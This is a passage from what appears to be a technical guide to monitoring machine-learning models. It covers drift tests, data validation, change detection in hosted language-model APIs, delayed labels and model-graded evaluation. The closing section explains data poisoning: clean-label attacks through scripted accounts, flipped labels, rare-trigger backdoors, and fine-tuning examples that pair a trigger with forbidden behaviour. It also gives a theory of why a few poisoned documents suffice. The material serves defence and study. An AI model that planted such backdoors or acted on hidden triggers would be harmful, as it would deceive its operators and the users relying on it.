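A simple kernel scores 1 for identical rows and 0 otherwise. In the example, two rows from the same period match half the time, while rows from different periods never match, so MMD² is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2(0) = 1. If nothing had changed, rows from different periods would also match half the time, and MMD² would be 0.5 + 0.5 − 2(0.5) = 0. The analyst can set the threshold with a *permutation test*, which involves pooling the rows, shuffling them at random into two groups many times, and seeing how large the MMD gets by chance.

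The test's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. It compares about two million pairs of rows when each side has 1,000 rows, and about two trillion when each side has a million. The result also depends on how close two rows must be for the kernel to treat them as similar, and the test becomes less able to detect differences as the number of features grows.

Another method is to train a classifier to tell old rows from new ones. The analyst labels the old rows 0 and the new rows 1, trains on half of them and tests on the other half. If the periods are alike, the classifier will be right about 50% of the time. With 1,000 test rows, an accuracy above about 52.6% would be significant at the 5% level. The analyst can then look at the rows the classifier most confidently labels as new to see what has changed. But this method needs enough data to train on, and the classifier can rely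 on differences that don't matter. If the features include a subscriber number that rises with every new account, the classifier may do very well without revealing anything useful.

A team can also run a KS test on the model's scores, which combine hundreds of features into one number. This filters out drift in features the model barely uses, but can miss changes that offset each other. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a population in which one attribute moves applicants towards lower risk and another towards higher risk, so the average predicted risk stays the same.

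### How the methods compare

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) ran an influential early comparison of these methods on two sets of small images. They added noise, rotated images, removed examples of one class and made other changes, affecting 10%, 50% or all of the images. They measured the share of these changes that each method detected at the 5% significance level, given between 10 and 10,000 new images.

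| Method | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| KS tests on the image model's outputs | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on images compressed by an untrained neural network | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Classifier for old and new images | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

KS tests on the model's outputs were the best method overall. The classifier did badly with few images but caught up as the number grew. The best method detected 54% of large changes with 20 images, but needed 10,000 images to detect the same share of small changes.

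These results may not carry over to churn prediction. The image models returned ten probabilities for each image, one per class, while a churn model returns a single score, in which changes can more easily cancel out. There is also little evidence from live systems. Of the 78 sources in the review by Naveed and colleagues that present a monitoring method or tool, 45 include no formal evaluation and only nine report a test in live production.

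### A significant change may not be important

With equal numbers of records, n, on each side, the KS threshold at the 5% level is approximately

D = 1.358 · √(2/n)

The threshold for an alarm is 0.061 with 1,000 records in each sample and 0.0019 with a million. With a million, the test would raise an alarm if the share of light listeners rose from 26% to 26.2%. A large service would therefore get alarms almost constantly, because no real population is that stable.

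du Pisanie and colleagues give a similar example from banking. If 50% of a bank's customers were men when it built a scorecard, and 50.5% of a new sample of 100,000 are men, the KS test gives a p-value of 0.15%. Most analysts would call that difference trivial. Rabanser and colleagues even found a significant difference between the standard training and test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers usually treat as one population. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. The difference did no apparent harm to the model.

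One remedy is to measure the size of a change separately from the evidence that it exists. For this, du Pisanie and colleagues suggest the *overlap*, which adds up the smaller of the old and new shares in each bin. In our listening example, the overlap is 25 + 25 + 20 + 10 = 80%, so a fifth of subscribers would have to change bins to restore the old distribution. For the bank's customers, it is 99.5%. Unlike a p-value, the overlap doesn't shrink towards zero just because there are more records.

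Potgieter and colleagues also use a statistical test, but it raises an alarm only if the data provide good evidence of a change larger than the analyst has chosen to tolerate, say 5 percentage points in any category. This works well for large samples. However, the right tolerance depends on the model. Ozechi's fraud experiment showed that when more than half of the features drift, one model can keep its accuracy while another loses it.

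### Two hundred tests a day

Most models have many features, and testing each one adds false alarms. A team that tests 200 independent features every day at the 5% level can expect 200 × 0.05 = 10 false alarms a day when nothing has changed. The chance of a day without any is about 1 in 28,000. If the features depend on each other, the average is still 10, but the alarms come in clusters that look more like a real fault.

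The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each feature then gets a level of 0.025%, and the chance of any false alarm on a given day falls to about 5%, which means false alarms on about 18 days a year. But with 1,000 records in each sample, the KS threshold for each feature rises from 0.061 to 0.095, so some real changes will go undetected for longer.

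These calculations also assume that the records are independent. At the streaming service, most of today's subscribers were also subscribers last month, which makes the two samples more alike than independent samples would be. Weekends and holidays make them less alike. In their survey of monitoring research, Leest and colleagues report that such tests raise too many alerts when teams set thresholds without knowledge of the business. A team can set a more realistic threshold by running the same comparison on past weeks when the model worked well and seeing how much the statistic varied.

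### Choosing the window

A fixed reference becomes outdated. If the service compares every month with January, it will get an alarm each December because of holiday listening, and eventually an alarm every month as its audience changes. A rolling reference, such as the previous week, avoids this but can miss slow drift because the reference gradually changes too. Suppose the share of light listeners rises by half a percentage point a week. Two successive weeks would differ by only 0.005, far below the KS threshold of 0.061 for 1,000 records a side. Against a fixed reference, the difference would pass that threshold in week 13 and reach 0.26 after a year, but the rolling comparison would raise no alarm except by chance.

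Comparing new data with both recent and older reference data catches sudden and slow changes, and comparing it with the same weeks last year helps account for seasonal patterns. If the model has just gone live, the training data should also serve as a reference, to reveal any training-serving skew.

The length of the current window also affects how soon a test detects a fault. In an earlier example, a join failed for half of subscribers and the recorded share of light listeners rose from 26% to 63%. On the first day of the fault, the gap is 0.37 in a one-day window but only 0.053 in a seven-day window, because the other six days are normal. A test on 1,000 records would miss the smaller gap. A one-day window reveals the fault sooner, but it has fewer records and its data vary with the day of the week.

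### What the inputs cannot reveal

None of these methods can detect a change that affects only P(Y|X), the share who leave among subscribers with given inputs. A test on the inputs uses only X, so the chance of an alarm depends only on P(X). If P(X) is the same as before, a test at the 5% level will raise an alarm 5% of the time, however much P(Y|X) has changed. More data or a better test on the inputs won't change this. Testing the model's scores doesn't help either, because the model calculates them from X.

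In the podcast example, the numbers of light and heavy listeners stayed the same while fewer light listeners left. In practice, new habits often change the inputs too, since people who take up podcasts may play less music. A test may then raise an alarm, but the size of the change in listening doesn't measure how much the risk of leaving has changed. Methods that track the model's error rate can detect the change in risk directly, but they need outcomes. Estimating accuracy without outcomes requires assumptions about P(Y|X).

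### Rules for valid data

*Data validation* finds many data faults more directly than statistical tests do. It checks recorded data against explicit rules. These specify which columns a table must have and of what type (its *schema*), which values are possible, how many may be missing and how old the data may be. A rule that no monthly payment may exceed 50 would catch the first payment of 999, which the KS test missed. The table gives example rules for the streaming service, with invented limits.

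| Fault | Rule that detects it | A similar fault that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Members leave their birth date blank | At most 2% of birth dates are missing | Members enter 1 January 1990 to skip the question |
| The join to the listening log fails | At least 99% of active subscribers have a matching record | The join matches subscribers to the wrong records |
| The listening snapshot doesn't refresh | The newest event is less than 24 hours old | Half of the events are missing, but the newest is recent |
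| The payment system adds a new code | Every code is on an approved list | An old code now stands for a different payment type |
| Billing records cents as whole units | A monthly payment is between 0 and 50 | A currency error turns 9.99 into 12.50 |

Where a check runs affects what it can detect, because the data will look complete if the software has already filled missing birth dates with a default age. The freshness rule is especially useful because comparing distributions can easily miss a stale snapshot. Rules also go out of date, for example when the service introduces an annual plan that costs more than 50. They offer limited protection against tampering, since a careful attacker can submit values that satisfy every rule.

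Software can write some of the rules. Naveed and colleagues cite TensorFlow Data Validation, a Google tool that infers a schema from existing data and flags records that don't fit it. Human knowledge still matters for rules such as the expected share of positive predictions.

For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues asked 37 practitioners in seven focus groups what their teams recorded. Six groups tracked summaries of the model's predictions, such as the share that were positive, and five tracked summaries of its inputs, such as the share of missing values. Only two had explicit rules for feature values (for example, that a user's age must be between 18 and 100), and two tracked source-table measures such as row counts. Seven groups are too few to estimate how common each practice is, but the pattern makes diagnosis harder,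 because a change in the predictions shows that something has happened without showing where.

### Text and hosted language models

Because text has no columns to sort into bins, a team can convert each message into an *embedding*, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers that a neural network produces so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The team can then use MMD or an old-versus-new classifier to compare the embeddings of last month's customer questions with this week's. This could reveal a surge of complaints about a new app, but it can miss changes because different texts may have nearly the same embedding. Replacing the network would also change every embedding at once, even if customers were asking the same questions. Like any test on inputs, this comparison can't show that the right answer to a familiar question has changed.

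A team can detect a change in the language model itself by sending it the same prompts every day. Because the inputs don't change, a lasting change in the distribution of answers must come from the model or the software around it. The test has to allow for random variation, since a language model may answer the same prompt in different ways.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied MMD to the text of such answers, using a kernel that compares them piece by piece. With an average of ten answers per prompt, their test had a median *power* (the chance of detecting a real change) of 77.4% across various alterations to a model. They also tested 31 services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers with a different distribution from those of the models Meta had released.

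*You've Changed* (2025) used a KS test on linguistic features of the answers and also told models apart, but small changes are harder to detect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) ran the MMD test on smaller models after *quantization*, which saves money by storing a model's parameters less precisely. The test detected the change less than 20% of the time, and usually only about 5% of the time, which is how often a test at the 5% level raises a false alarm when nothing has changed.

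Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a more sensitive and much cheaper signal in the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. The researchers repeatedly sent the letter "x", requested one token, and used a permutation test to compare the average log-probabilities over time. To measure sensitivity, they built a benchmark called TinyChange with 290 altered versions of five open models. The alterations ranged from one step of further training to the removal of most of a model's parameters.

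The table shows each method's AUC and the cost of hourly checks for a year at the prices the researchers assumed for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. AUC is the chance that a method ranks a changed model above an unchanged one, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
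| MMD on the text of answers | 0.670 | $146 |

The uncertainty ranges of the first two methods overlap, so the difference in cost is clearer than the difference in accuracy. The cheap method also needs log-probabilities, which only 23% of the working services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, returned.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. Their method searches for prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. The researchers set the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so it should always pick the most probable token. On a tied prompt, however, tiny variations in computation make the model return sometimes one token and sometimes the other. A slight change to the model breaks the tie, and it then returns only one of them.

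Such prompts are easy to find by sending random short inputs three times each and keeping those that give different answers. One prompt isn't enough for monitoring, because if two tokens are equally likely, three draws will all give the same token a quarter of the time even when the model hasn't changed. The method therefore averages over five prompts, comparing three new draws from each with 50 reference draws. On an expanded version of the TinyChange benchmark with nine models, it reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. An MMD test reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. Both comparisons come from the team that developed the winning methods and the benchmark, so an independent test would be valuable.

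Both methods have also run on live services. The log-probability study checked 189 of them hourly for more than four months, comparing each set of 24 readings with the previous 24. It required a jump to be at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average and to meet a minimum absolute size, and found 37 suspected changes on 29 services. When the researchers asked providers for details, two declined to give any and two didn't reply. The 2026 study checked 53 services daily for 23 days against a fixed reference. It counted a change only if the answers stayed different for at least four days, and found eight. Together AI's public change log confirmed one of them, a redirection from one Mistral model to another. The rest are unconfirmed, so nobody can calculate how many were false alarms.

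Fixed prompts can miss a fault that affects only some requests. The 2026 paper cites bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks. If such a fault struck at random, it would affect only two or three of 15 daily test requests. A detector that responds to a single step of training will also raise alarms over changes that no customer would notice. The 2025 paper therefore recommends using these cheap checks to trigger a fuller investigation. The streaming service could then run old complaints with known categories through the model and count how many it still sorts correctly.

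## Measuring accuracy when outcomes arrive late

Tests on inputs can't detect a change in P(Y|X), so a team eventually has to compare predictions with outcomes. Outcomes take 37 days to arrive for churn and up to a year for loan defaults. For card fraud the wait varies, because a bank may not learn that a payment was fraudulent until the customer disputes it weeks later.

The outcomes that arrive first are a biased sample. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, point out that early labels over-represent whichever class the organisation can confirm sooner. After three months, a lender knows about some defaults but can't confirm any good loans. In churn prediction, renewals are confirmed first. Counting only predictions whose full waiting period has passed avoids this bias, but it measures accuracy only on predictions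 made at least that long ago.

### Outcomes that never arrive

If a lender refuses a loan, it never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes this *selective labels problem* in lending and criminal justice. Suppose a lender refuses every applicant whom its model expects to default:

| | Applicants | Would default | Outcome known? |
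|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 800 | 40 | Yes |
| Refused | 200 | 60 | No |

The model is right about 760 of the accepted applicants and 60 of the refused ones, so its accuracy is 82%. It catches 60 of the 100 defaulters, a sensitivity of 60%. The lender's records cover only the 800 loans it made. On those loans, the model's accuracy is 95% and its sensitivity is zero, because it missed every defaulter on record.

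One remedy is a random audit, in which the lender accepts some applicants it would otherwise refuse. If it accepts a random 20 of the 200 refused applicants, about six will default. Each audited applicant represents ten refused ones, so the lender can estimate that 60 of the 200 would have defaulted. The lender takes on about six bad loans to get this estimate, which is still rough, with a standard error of about 20 defaulters.

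*Reject inference* avoids that cost by guessing the missing outcomes. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) trains a simple model on accepted applicants and uses it to label the refused applicants whose outcomes the model predicts most confidently. This works if refused applicants repay at the same rate as accepted applicants with the same recorded features. If loan officers refused people for reasons that aren't in the data, the guesses will be too optimistic.

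### DDM compares the error rate with its minimum

Once outcomes do arrive, software can track the model's errors and raise an alarm when they become more frequent. The *drift detection method* (DDM) dates from 2004 and is still a standard baseline. Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, define it as follows:

1. After outcome number i, calculate the error rate so far, pᵢ, and its standard deviation, sᵢ = √[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/i].
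2. Whenever pᵢ + sᵢ reaches a new low, save the two values as p_min and s_min.
3. Issue a warning if pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 2·s_min.
4. Declare drift if pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 3·s_min, and train a new model on the cases since the warning.

Suppose the churn model has been wrong about 5% of 10,000 subscribers, and the error rate and its standard deviation are both at their lowest so far. Then s_min is 0.0022 and the drift threshold is 0.05 + 3(0.0022) = 0.0565. If the error rate doubles to 10%, the running average climbs slowly because it still includes the first 10,000 outcomes. The detector gives a warning after about 460 new outcomes and signals drift after about 960.

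The minimum error rate that DDM records can cause false alarms. DDM's normal approximation needs about 30 outcomes, so checks usually start at that point. A model with a 5% error rate has a 21% chance of making no mistakes in its first 30 predictions. If that happens, p_min and s_min are both zero, and DDM declares drift at the next mistake.

Gama and colleagues tested DDM on eight artificial datasets with known changes. On one of them, it reduced a decision tree's final error from 38% to 14% but barely helped a perceptron, a simple linear model. It raised no alarms on census data from a single point in time, which contained no drift.

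### ADWIN cuts its window

*Adaptive windowing* (ADWIN), introduced by Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, doesn't compare errors with a past minimum. It keeps a window of recent errors and tries different points at which to split it into an older part and a newer part. If the parts have n₀ and n₁ outcomes and average error rates μ₀ and μ₁, it drops the older part when

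|μ₀ − μ₁| > ε, where ε = √[ln(4n/δ) / (2m)]

Here n = n₀ + n₁ is the length of the window, m = n₀n₁/n, and δ limits the false alarm rate. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives the same threshold in its comparison of detectors. The window grows while the error rate is stable and shrinks after a change, so nobody has to choose its length in advance.

The table shows how many new outcomes each detector needs to detect a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10%, if errors arrive at exactly those rates and δ is 0.05.

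| Outcomes before the change | DDM | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 960 | 3,860 |
| 100,000 | 2,840 | 3,290 |
| 1,000,000 | 8,800 | 3,650 |

DDM detects drift more slowly as its history grows, because each new error changes the running average less. ADWIN compares new outcomes directly with old ones, so a long history does little harm. ADWIN's original threshold is conservative when errors are rare, and common implementations use a tighter one that accounts for their low variance.

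The detectors DDM and ADWIN both did poorly in a small test in *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026), with ten runs for each type of data stream. With standard settings, DDM raised an alarm in 80% of runs where nothing had changed. ADWIN raised fewer false alarms but missed 60% of the changes in one type of stream.

A detector that tracks overall error can also react to label shift. The churn model in the earlier example had an error rate of 5.3% when 2% of subscribers left and 6.5% when 10% did, although its sensitivity and false-positive rate were the same. In simulations by Prati and de Faria, this effect raised DDM's false-alarm rate by up to 70 percentage points. Tracking the error rates of leavers and stayers separately removed the extra false alarms, but it leaves fewer outcomes for each test. The chance of detecting a 20-point drop in sensitivity was 19% with about 25 positive cases after the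 change, and 85% with about 250.

### How delay moves the alarm

Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, describe monitoring as running on two clocks. Checks on inputs can use data up to the present, t, while checks on errors can use only predictions made up to t − τ, where τ is the label delay. The date of an alarm is therefore

date of the change + label delay + time to collect enough outcomes

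Suppose the churn model's error rate doubles on 1 March and the service scores 1,000 subscribers a day. To detect the change, DDM needs about one day's worth of outcomes and ADWIN about four days' worth. Those outcomes arrive 37 days after the scores, so DDM would raise its alarm on about 7 April and ADWIN on about 10 April. Using the faster detector brings the alarm forward by only about three days, because most of the wait is for outcomes to arrive.

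Oda measured the effect of late labels with his own detector, which compares both inputs and outcomes between two periods. With immediate labels, it detected concept drift after 1,300 records. Delaying the labels by 1,000 records moved detection to 2,300 records, and delaying them by 2,000 moved it to 3,300. Detection of covariate shift, which needs no labels, was not delayed.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested a detector that raises an alarm when precision falls. The alarm came several steps late when labels were delayed by a week, and never came when they were delayed by a month. However, the simulation lasted only about 34 days, so hardly any of the labels delayed by a month arrived before it ended.

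Late outcomes may also reflect a relationship that no longer exists. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) measures this with the ratio of the label delay to the duration of the drift. At a ratio of 0.25, the old relationship still largely holds when labels arrive, while at 2 a new one has completely replaced it. If a two-week promotion changes who leaves the streaming service, the first outcomes will arrive after the promotion has ended, and a model retrained on them would learn behaviour that has disappeared.

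### How many outcomes a small fall requires

A doubled error rate is easy to see compared with a fall in accuracy from 95% to 94%. To compare accuracy a₀ in one sample with a₁ in another, each sample needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [a₀(1 − a₀) + a₁(1 − a₁)] / (a₀ − a₁)²

outcomes. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power to detect a real fall of this size at 80%. For 95% and 94%,

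n = 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0564) / 0.0001 ≈ 8,150

The formula divides by the square of the difference, so detecting a larger fall takes far fewer outcomes. Detecting a fall to 93% takes about 2,210 outcomes in each sample, and a fall to 90% about 430.

Only outcomes from a subgroup's own members can be used to measure accuracy within that subgroup. The table shows how many outcomes the service must collect per sample to detect the same one-point fall within a group.

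| Group's share of subscribers | Outcomes needed per sample | Time at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8,150 | 8 days |
| 10% | 81,500 | 82 days |
| 2% | 407,500 | 408 days |

The 10% row also applies to sensitivity when 10% of subscribers leave, because sensitivity depends only on leavers. Detecting a one-point fall in the smallest group is practically impossible, because it would take 408 days, and the model and the population will both have changed by then.

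A large fall in accuracy within a small group is hard to detect in the overall figure. If accuracy in the 2% group drops from 95% to 45%, overall accuracy drops by one point, and detecting that takes 8,150 outcomes per sample. Testing the group by itself takes about 15 of its members, or 750 subscribers in all. However, the team has to know which group to test, and testing many groups makes false alarms more likely.

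### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

A team that can't wait can estimate the model's current accuracy from old outcomes and new inputs. *Importance weighting* takes the labelled reference data and gives more weight to the kinds of case that have become more common:

estimated error = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ)·eᵢ, where w(x) = p₁(x)/p₀(x)

Here eᵢ is 1 if the model was wrong about reference case i and 0 if it was right, and p₀ and p₁ are the old and new distributions of inputs. With many features, a classifier trained to distinguish old rows from new ones can supply the weights. If it was trained on equal numbers of each and gives a row a probability c of being new, that row's weight is c/(1 − c).

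In an earlier example, the churn model was wrong about 30% of light listeners and 10% of heavy listeners, and light listeners grew from 20% to 60% of subscribers. Light listeners therefore get a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and heavy listeners get 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The estimated error is 0.2 × 3 × 30% + 0.8 × 0.5 × 10% = 22%, which is correct if P(Y|X) has stayed the same. But if the error on light listeners has risen to 40%, the true error is 28%, while the estimate is still 22%.

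The method also needs enough reference cases of each kind. With these weights, 1,000 reference cases give an estimate about as precise as 500 unweighted ones would. If light listeners had made up 1% of the reference data, the estimate would be only as precise as one from about 28 unweighted cases, because ten people would determine most of the result.

Leest and colleagues tested importance weighting on the KKBOX churn data by increasing the share of less active users. The method's estimate of the F1 score (from 0 to 1) was off by 0.01 on average, compared with 0.12 for assuming that nothing had changed. With a broken join, importance weighting was less accurate than that assumption.

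Under label shift, the weights depend on the outcome instead: w(y) = P₁(y)/P₀(y). The team can find the new share of leavers, π, from the share of subscribers the model flags. If sensitivity s and false-positive rate f are unchanged,

π = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

With s = 80% and f = 5%, a fall in flags from 12.5% to 6.5% of subscribers implies that π has fallen from 10% to 2%, provided P(X|Y) has stayed the same. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) tested what happens when P(X|Y) changes, using simulated data in which each class had become more spread out. In small samples, the 90% confidence regions for the weights still contained the true values at least 90% of the time, because the regions were wide. As the sample grew, they narrowed around the wrong values, so they contained the true values less often.

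*Confidence-based estimation* uses the model's own scores for the new cases. If qᵢ is the predicted probability that subscriber i will leave, and the model predicts whichever outcome is more likely, then

estimated accuracy = (1/n) Σ max(qᵢ, 1 − qᵢ)

Scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 give an estimated accuracy of (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.8)/3 = 80%. The method assumes that the scores are *calibrated* on the new data, meaning that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 leave.

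Covariate shift alone can break calibration, a problem that *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) tries to fix. Suppose the model gives a score of 0.3 to two equally large groups of subscribers, and 20% of the first group and 40% of the second leave. The score is right on average. If the second group grows to 90% of these subscribers, 38% of them will leave, even though P(Y|X) hasn't changed within either group.

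Neither method can detect pure concept drift. In the podcast example, all the importance weights would be 1, and the model would return the same scores as before. If the service gave discounts to all light listeners, both methods would still estimate that 31% of the discounts went to people about to leave. The true figure would be 10%, and more data would only make the wrong estimate look more precise.

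Newer methods refine these estimates but don't remove the limitation. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) calibrates confidence separately for each class and extends the approach to precision, sensitivity, F1 and AUC. It found that combining several measures of confidence gave the best estimates. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), a study of image classifiers, explicitly covers only covariate shift.

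Prati and de Faria combine estimates with real outcomes. Their method counts each pending case using its calibrated probability, then replaces that probability with the outcome when it arrives. Concept drift therefore shows up eventually, but the calibration also relies on outcomes that have already arrived, so it lags by the same delay. In tests on real data, the method recovered the correct sensitivity in some settings but only partly corrected precision and F1. It works best when the delay is short compared with the period the team is measuring, because if the delay were longer than that period, the estimate would contain no outcomes from it.

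### Grading a language model's answers

For a chatbot, waiting may not help, because many questions have no single correct answer. A team can check a quoted price against the price list, but whether a reply to an angry customer was helpful is a matter of judgement. Customer ratings are selective, like loan outcomes, because most customers never leave one.

Human review starts with a random sample of conversations and a written set of criteria, such as whether the reply answered the question and whether the help pages support the answer. Two people should grade some of the same replies, to show how consistently they apply the criteria. Raw agreement can be misleading because reviewers sometimes agree by chance. If each reviewer passes 90% of replies at random, they will agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, so an agreement rate of 85% would be only slightly better than chance. *Cohen's kappa*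 corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which gives (85 − 82)/(100 − 82) = 0.17 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Because human review is slow, teams often have a second language model grade the answers against the same criteria. There is little evidence on how well this works in live systems. Naveed and colleagues found that most evidence on monitoring generative AI comes from non-academic sources and vendors' claims.

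A grader is a measuring instrument with its own error rates. Suppose it passes 95% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. If a share g of the chatbot's answers are good, the pass rate is

pass rate = 0.95g + 0.20(1 − g)

When 90% of answers are good, the grader passes 87.5%. When 80% are good, it passes 80%, so a 10-point fall in quality appears as a 7.5-point fall. Small changes also become harder to detect. Detecting a fall from 95% to 94% good answers takes about 23,100 graded answers in each sample instead of 8,150.

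Those extra answers are cheap to grade, but they help only if the grader's error rates stay the same. Suppose a new chatbot version's bad answers are more persuasive, so the grader passes 55% of them instead of 20%. If the share of good answers also falls from 90% to 80%, the pass rate barely moves, from 87.5% to 87%. Replacing the grader with a newer model can also change the pass rate even if the chatbot's answers stay the same.

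Human review of a random subset can correct for these errors. The team adds the average difference between human and model grades in the subset to the pass rate for all answers:

corrected estimate = pass rate for all answers + average (human grade − model grade) in the subset

With the original error rates and 90% good answers, 200 human reviews alone would give a margin of error of about 4.2 percentage points. Adding model grades for a very large number of answers reduces it to about 3.5 points, the same as 280 human reviews alone. The margin can't shrink much further without more human reviews or a better grader, because the size of the correction is uncertain.

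The subset also has to be representative. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) extends this kind of correction to data in which some people are more likely to have labels than others, such as patients in wealthy areas, who find it easier to attend medical appointments. If the streaming service mostly reviews conversations that led to complaints, it can similarly weight each reviewed conversation by 1 divided by its chance of selection. Conversations with no chance of selection remain unmeasured, however many others the team reviews.

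## How training data are poisoned

What an attacker can achieve by poisoning training data depends on which data they can change, how much they know about the model, and what they want it to do. Security researchers call a set of assumptions about these things a *threat model*.

### Access, knowledge and aims

An outsider can't edit the streaming service's churn labels, but anyone can open an account, play songs, and then renew or cancel, and the service's software will turn that behaviour into features and a label. The attacker imagined earlier did this with 540 scripted accounts, which lowered the apparent risk for light listeners from 31% to 10%. Every label was correct because the accounts really did renew, so checking the labels by hand would not reveal the attack. Researchers call this a *clean-label* attack. At 9.99 each, the 540 subscriptions cost about 5,400 a month. A contractor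 who writes the labels could get the same 10% by changing 54 of them from "left" to "renewed", but those labels would be wrong, and an audit might find them.

Attackers also differ in what they know. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard terms. A *white-box* attacker knows everything about the model, a *grey-box* attacker knows part of it, such as the training data or the design, and a *black-box* attacker can only send it inputs. Someone who plants web pages for future language models knows even less than a black-box attacker, because the model doesn't exist yet.

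Some authors use "poisoning" more broadly. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) separates data poisoning, in which the victim trains a model on bad data, from *model poisoning*, in which the attacker controls the training and hands over a finished model. A company that downloads a ready-made model faces both risks.

An attacker's simplest aim is to make a model worse in general, but this takes a lot of bad data. If an attacker reversed a random 10% of the churn labels, 35% of light listeners would seem to leave instead of 31%, and 12% of heavy listeners instead of 3%. The model's scores would be wrong but would still rank light listeners as the greater risk.

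Other attackers want the model to make errors on inputs they choose. The 540 accounts affect only the scores of light listeners, and the attacker has nothing more to do once the model is in use.

A *backdoor* is planted behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a chosen trigger. Suppose 50 accounts share a rare combination of feature values, and all of them cancel. The model may learn that this combination predicts cancellation, and a subscriber who reproduces it could then collect a discount every month. The model works as before for everyone else, so an ordinary accuracy test would not detect the backdoor.

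### Why a few examples can be enough

Training looks for the model with the lowest average loss. If a share ε of the examples is poisoned, the average has two parts, which Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, write as

L = (1 − ε) · L_clean + ε · L_poisoned

When a fraction ε of the training data is poisoned, the average training loss is the sum of the average loss on clean examples, weighted by 1 − ε, and the average loss on poisoned examples, weighted by ε. If the clean and poisoned examples concern different inputs, a flexible model can reduce both losses at once, so it doesn't matter much that the poisoned examples have a small weight.

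The churn model illustrates this. Suppose c genuine subscribers have a certain set of features and leave at rate r, and an attacker adds m records with the same features that all show a departure. The prediction with the lowest loss for that input is then

prediction = (c·r + m) / (c + m)

The table shows the effect of 50 poisoned records.

| Features of the poisoned records | Genuine records with those features | Prediction without poison | Prediction with poison |
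|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy listening | 740 | 3% | 9% |
| Heavy listening, with 100 times as much clean data | 74,000 | 3% | 3% |
| A combination that no genuine subscriber has | 0 | no data | 100% |
| The same combination, with 100 times as much clean data | 0 | no data | 100% |

Adding clean data dilutes an attack on a common input, where the effect depends on the poisoned share of the data, but not an attack whose trigger appears only in the poisoned records. The trigger must stay rare as the dataset grows. If two genuine subscribers in the smaller dataset had the combination and stayed, the larger one would have about 200 such people, and the same 50 poisoned records would move the prediction only to 20%. The poisoned records also need consistent labels. If no genuine subscriber had the combination but 25 of the 50 poisoned accounts had renewed, the model would predict a risk of 50%.

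Real models don't fit every input separately. Software that builds decision trees often requires a minimum group size, which could rule out a separate branch for 50 records. A neural network uses the same parameters for all inputs and learns in small steps, each of which reduces the loss on a batch of examples. If training uses every document once, 250 poisoned documents will push the network towards the backdoor about 250 times, however many clean documents there are. Few clean documents contain the trigger, so few steps directly counteract this. This plausibly explains the experiments below, but nobody has proved it for large networks.

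A model's general quality, by contrast, depends on the share of its training data that is poisoned. Halder and colleagues prove that, under a smoothness assumption, the damage to performance on clean data is proportional to ε², where ε is the poisoned share, so cutting the share from 1% to 0.1% would reduce the damage a hundredfold. When they trained language models on partly corrupted text, the damage followed a power of ε, but the exponent was not a whole number and varied with the model's size and the length of training. They suggest that this is because much of the information in real data is in rare examples, which breaks the smoothness assumption.

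### Points of entry

Most models take in data from several places that outsiders can reach.

| Point of entry | Who can write to it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scraped web pages | Anyone who can publish a page or post a comment | The same false claim under many articles |
| Public datasets | Contributors, and the owners of any websites the dataset links to | An image that changes after the dataset's release |
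| User feedback | Any user | Organised high ratings for bad answers |
| Outsourced labelling | Contractors and their staff | Subscribers who left, labelled as renewals |
| Fine-tuning data | Whoever supplies the examples | A few examples that pair a trigger with forbidden behaviour |
| Live traffic | Any user, repeatedly | Scripted listening accounts |

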